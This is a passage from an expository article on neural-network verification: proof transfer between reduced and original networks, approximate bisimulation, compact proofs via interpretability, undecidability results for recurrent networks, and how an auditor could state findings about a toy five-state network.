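| Neurons removed | Proofs transferred, out of 200 | Time in minutes |
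|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 |

In the last row, the reduced network was provably robust on 196 images, nearly all of those tested, but the error margin was too wide for any of these proofs to apply to the original network.

Even the 195 transferred proofs hold only if the transfer theorem's margin covers every altered image. The margin accounts for the distance between each neuron and its representative, but the paper defines this distance only on the sampled inputs, so the margin may be too small for other inputs. For example, suppose two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1), and the network outputs the first minus the second. Both neurons give 1 at x = 1, so a sample with only that input puts their distance at 0. The merged network then always outputs 0, but at x = 1.1 the original neurons give 1.1 and 1.2, so the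 original network outputs −0.1.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by bounding the difference between the outputs of two whole networks. They join a large network and a small imitation of it into one network that outputs this difference. They calculate a range that contains every output the joint network can produce for a given set of inputs. The largest difference in that range, ε, is therefore a bound for every input in the set, including untested ones.

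They applied this to 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each imitation has two layers of 10. If an imitation stays out of the unsafe region even after they widen that region by ε, the original is safe. This test showed that 18 networks were safe. It was inconclusive for the other nine, and checking the originals showed that six were safe and three were not.

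Checking the imitations first reduces the total verification time by only about a fifth. Checking all 27 originals took about 2,240 seconds, and checking the imitations took 13. But the nine uncertain cases included the five slowest, and rechecking all nine originals takes about 1,790 seconds. These times exclude calculating ε, which requires analysing a joint network that contains the original.

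The guarantees from Prabhakar and from Xiang and Shao apply to the original network, but they don't cover networks that feed their state back at every step, where errors could build up over time.

### Compact proofs

A good explanation should make it easier to prove things about a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

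In one network, raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the attention head then copies whatever it attends to. This explanation, which came from studying that network, also fitted the other 150 networks.

A brute-force proof of accuracy runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the explanation to cover many inputs at once and assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

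| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Attention and copying checked separately | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of one part | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. A further 16-fold reduction in operations loses another 25 points. Gross and colleagues attribute this loss to small errors with no visible structure. Each error is harmless in practice, but a proof that doesn't include how they combine must allow for the worst case. Worst-case transition bounds are loose for much the same reason.

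Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure an explanation's accuracy by how tight the bound is, and its simplicity by how short the proof is. By these measures, the two groups in the one-neuron network are an excellent explanation, because four short checks cover infinitely many strings.

We learn less from a loose bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to networks that learned operations from algebra, such as combining permutations. Failed proofs showed that the explanation of some networks was incomplete. But the paper treats a poor bound as only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof's estimates may have been more pessimistic than necessary. By contrast, passing the causal intervention tests was weaker evidence than failing them, because the interventions gave results in the same direction even for a network that could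 not work in the proposed way.

These networks are tiny, and people wrote the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this manual work the key bottleneck for larger models and suggests deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder.

### What no algorithm can decide

Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that whether a recurrent network matches a probabilistic automaton is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This is one of four related results, all about networks that assign a weight to every string, but their conditions differ.

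| Networks | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ReLU, rational weights, exact arithmetic | Are the weights equal for every string? | Undecidable |
| The same | Are they equal for every string up to a given length? | EXP-hard: as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time |
| Any computable activation function, if the weights of all strings sum to 1 | Do the weights of any string differ by more than c? | Decidable |
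| The same | Do they differ by more than c for any string up to a given length? | NP-hard: no fast method is known or expected |

The first result holds because these networks can simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that matches a one-state automaton if and only if a given program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever. So no algorithm can calculate a distance between such networks and automata either.

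In the decidable case, an algorithm can go through the strings one by one until those seen so far account for at least 1 − c of the total weight in both models. The two models' weights for any remaining string can then differ by at most c. But the procedure requires each model's string weights to sum to 1, and the paper cites an earlier proof that no algorithm can check whether they do for every ReLU network of this kind.

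The largest difference in any single string's probability is also a weak measure. Suppose a network spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 harmful strings and an automaton spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 harmless ones. No string's probability differs by more than 0.001 between them, although the two never produce the same string.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a recurrent network has finitely many states and the problem becomes decidable. It is still impractical, since 100 neurons with 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states. The NP-hardness result also holds at low precision and extends to LSTMs and GRUs. None of these results rules out a proof about one particular network.

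### Clusters as a source of hypotheses

Clusters can still be useful without a guarantee. K-means takes little computation and needs no labels, and its clusters can serve as hypotheses as long as a later test could reject them. Gross and colleagues examined one network informally before proving results about 151 networks. Chau and colleagues measured small errors, which suggests that a grouping may be accurate even when its bound is vacuous.

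The weakness of this approach is that tests can reject false hypotheses but don't generate new ones. K-means with k = 4 never returns D as a group, so a researcher who tests only hypotheses based on the clusters has no reason to ask where D leads. Searching for counterexamples, or working backwards from the harmful label, can lead the researcher to ask.

### What an auditor could say about the five-state example

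Suppose an auditor records 10,000 steps of the five-state network at the usual input rates. The table shows how far each claim holds for the k-means groups and for the coarsest bisimulation.

| Claim | {A, D}, {B1}, {B2}, {F} | {A}, {B1, B2}, {D}, {F} |
|---|---|---|
| Useful description | Yes: mostly a and b in turn, rarely x | Yes, and it shows where x comes from |
| Predicts outputs on this data | Yes, at every recorded step | Yes, at every recorded step |
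| Predicts dynamics | Only on average, one step ahead | Yes, at these input rates |
| The network uses the groups | No: swapping A for D changes the next output | Swapping B1 and B2 changes nothing later, as the claim requires |
| "Only D leads directly to harm" | The machine can't express this | True of the network on these inputs |

The auditor knows less than the table shows, because a recording gives counts instead of exact probabilities. With typical counts for a run of this length, a careful statement about the second grouping would be:

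> We recorded 10,000 steps with inputs at their normal rates. Four groups accounted for every output. The network moved from A to D on 10 of about 5,000 visits, so the true chance of that move is probably between 0.001 and 0.004. All 10 visits to D led to a harmful output, so with 95% confidence the chance of harm from D is above 0.74. All of the roughly 5,000 visits to B1 and B2 led back to A, so any other move from there has a chance below about 0.0006 at these input rates. We did not test other inputs, and we counted only harm that our label detects.

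The exact transition table would let the auditor replace 0.74 with 1 and rule out other moves from B1 and B2, but only for the recorded inputs. Extending the claim to every input would require a proof based on the weights, like the one for the single neuron.
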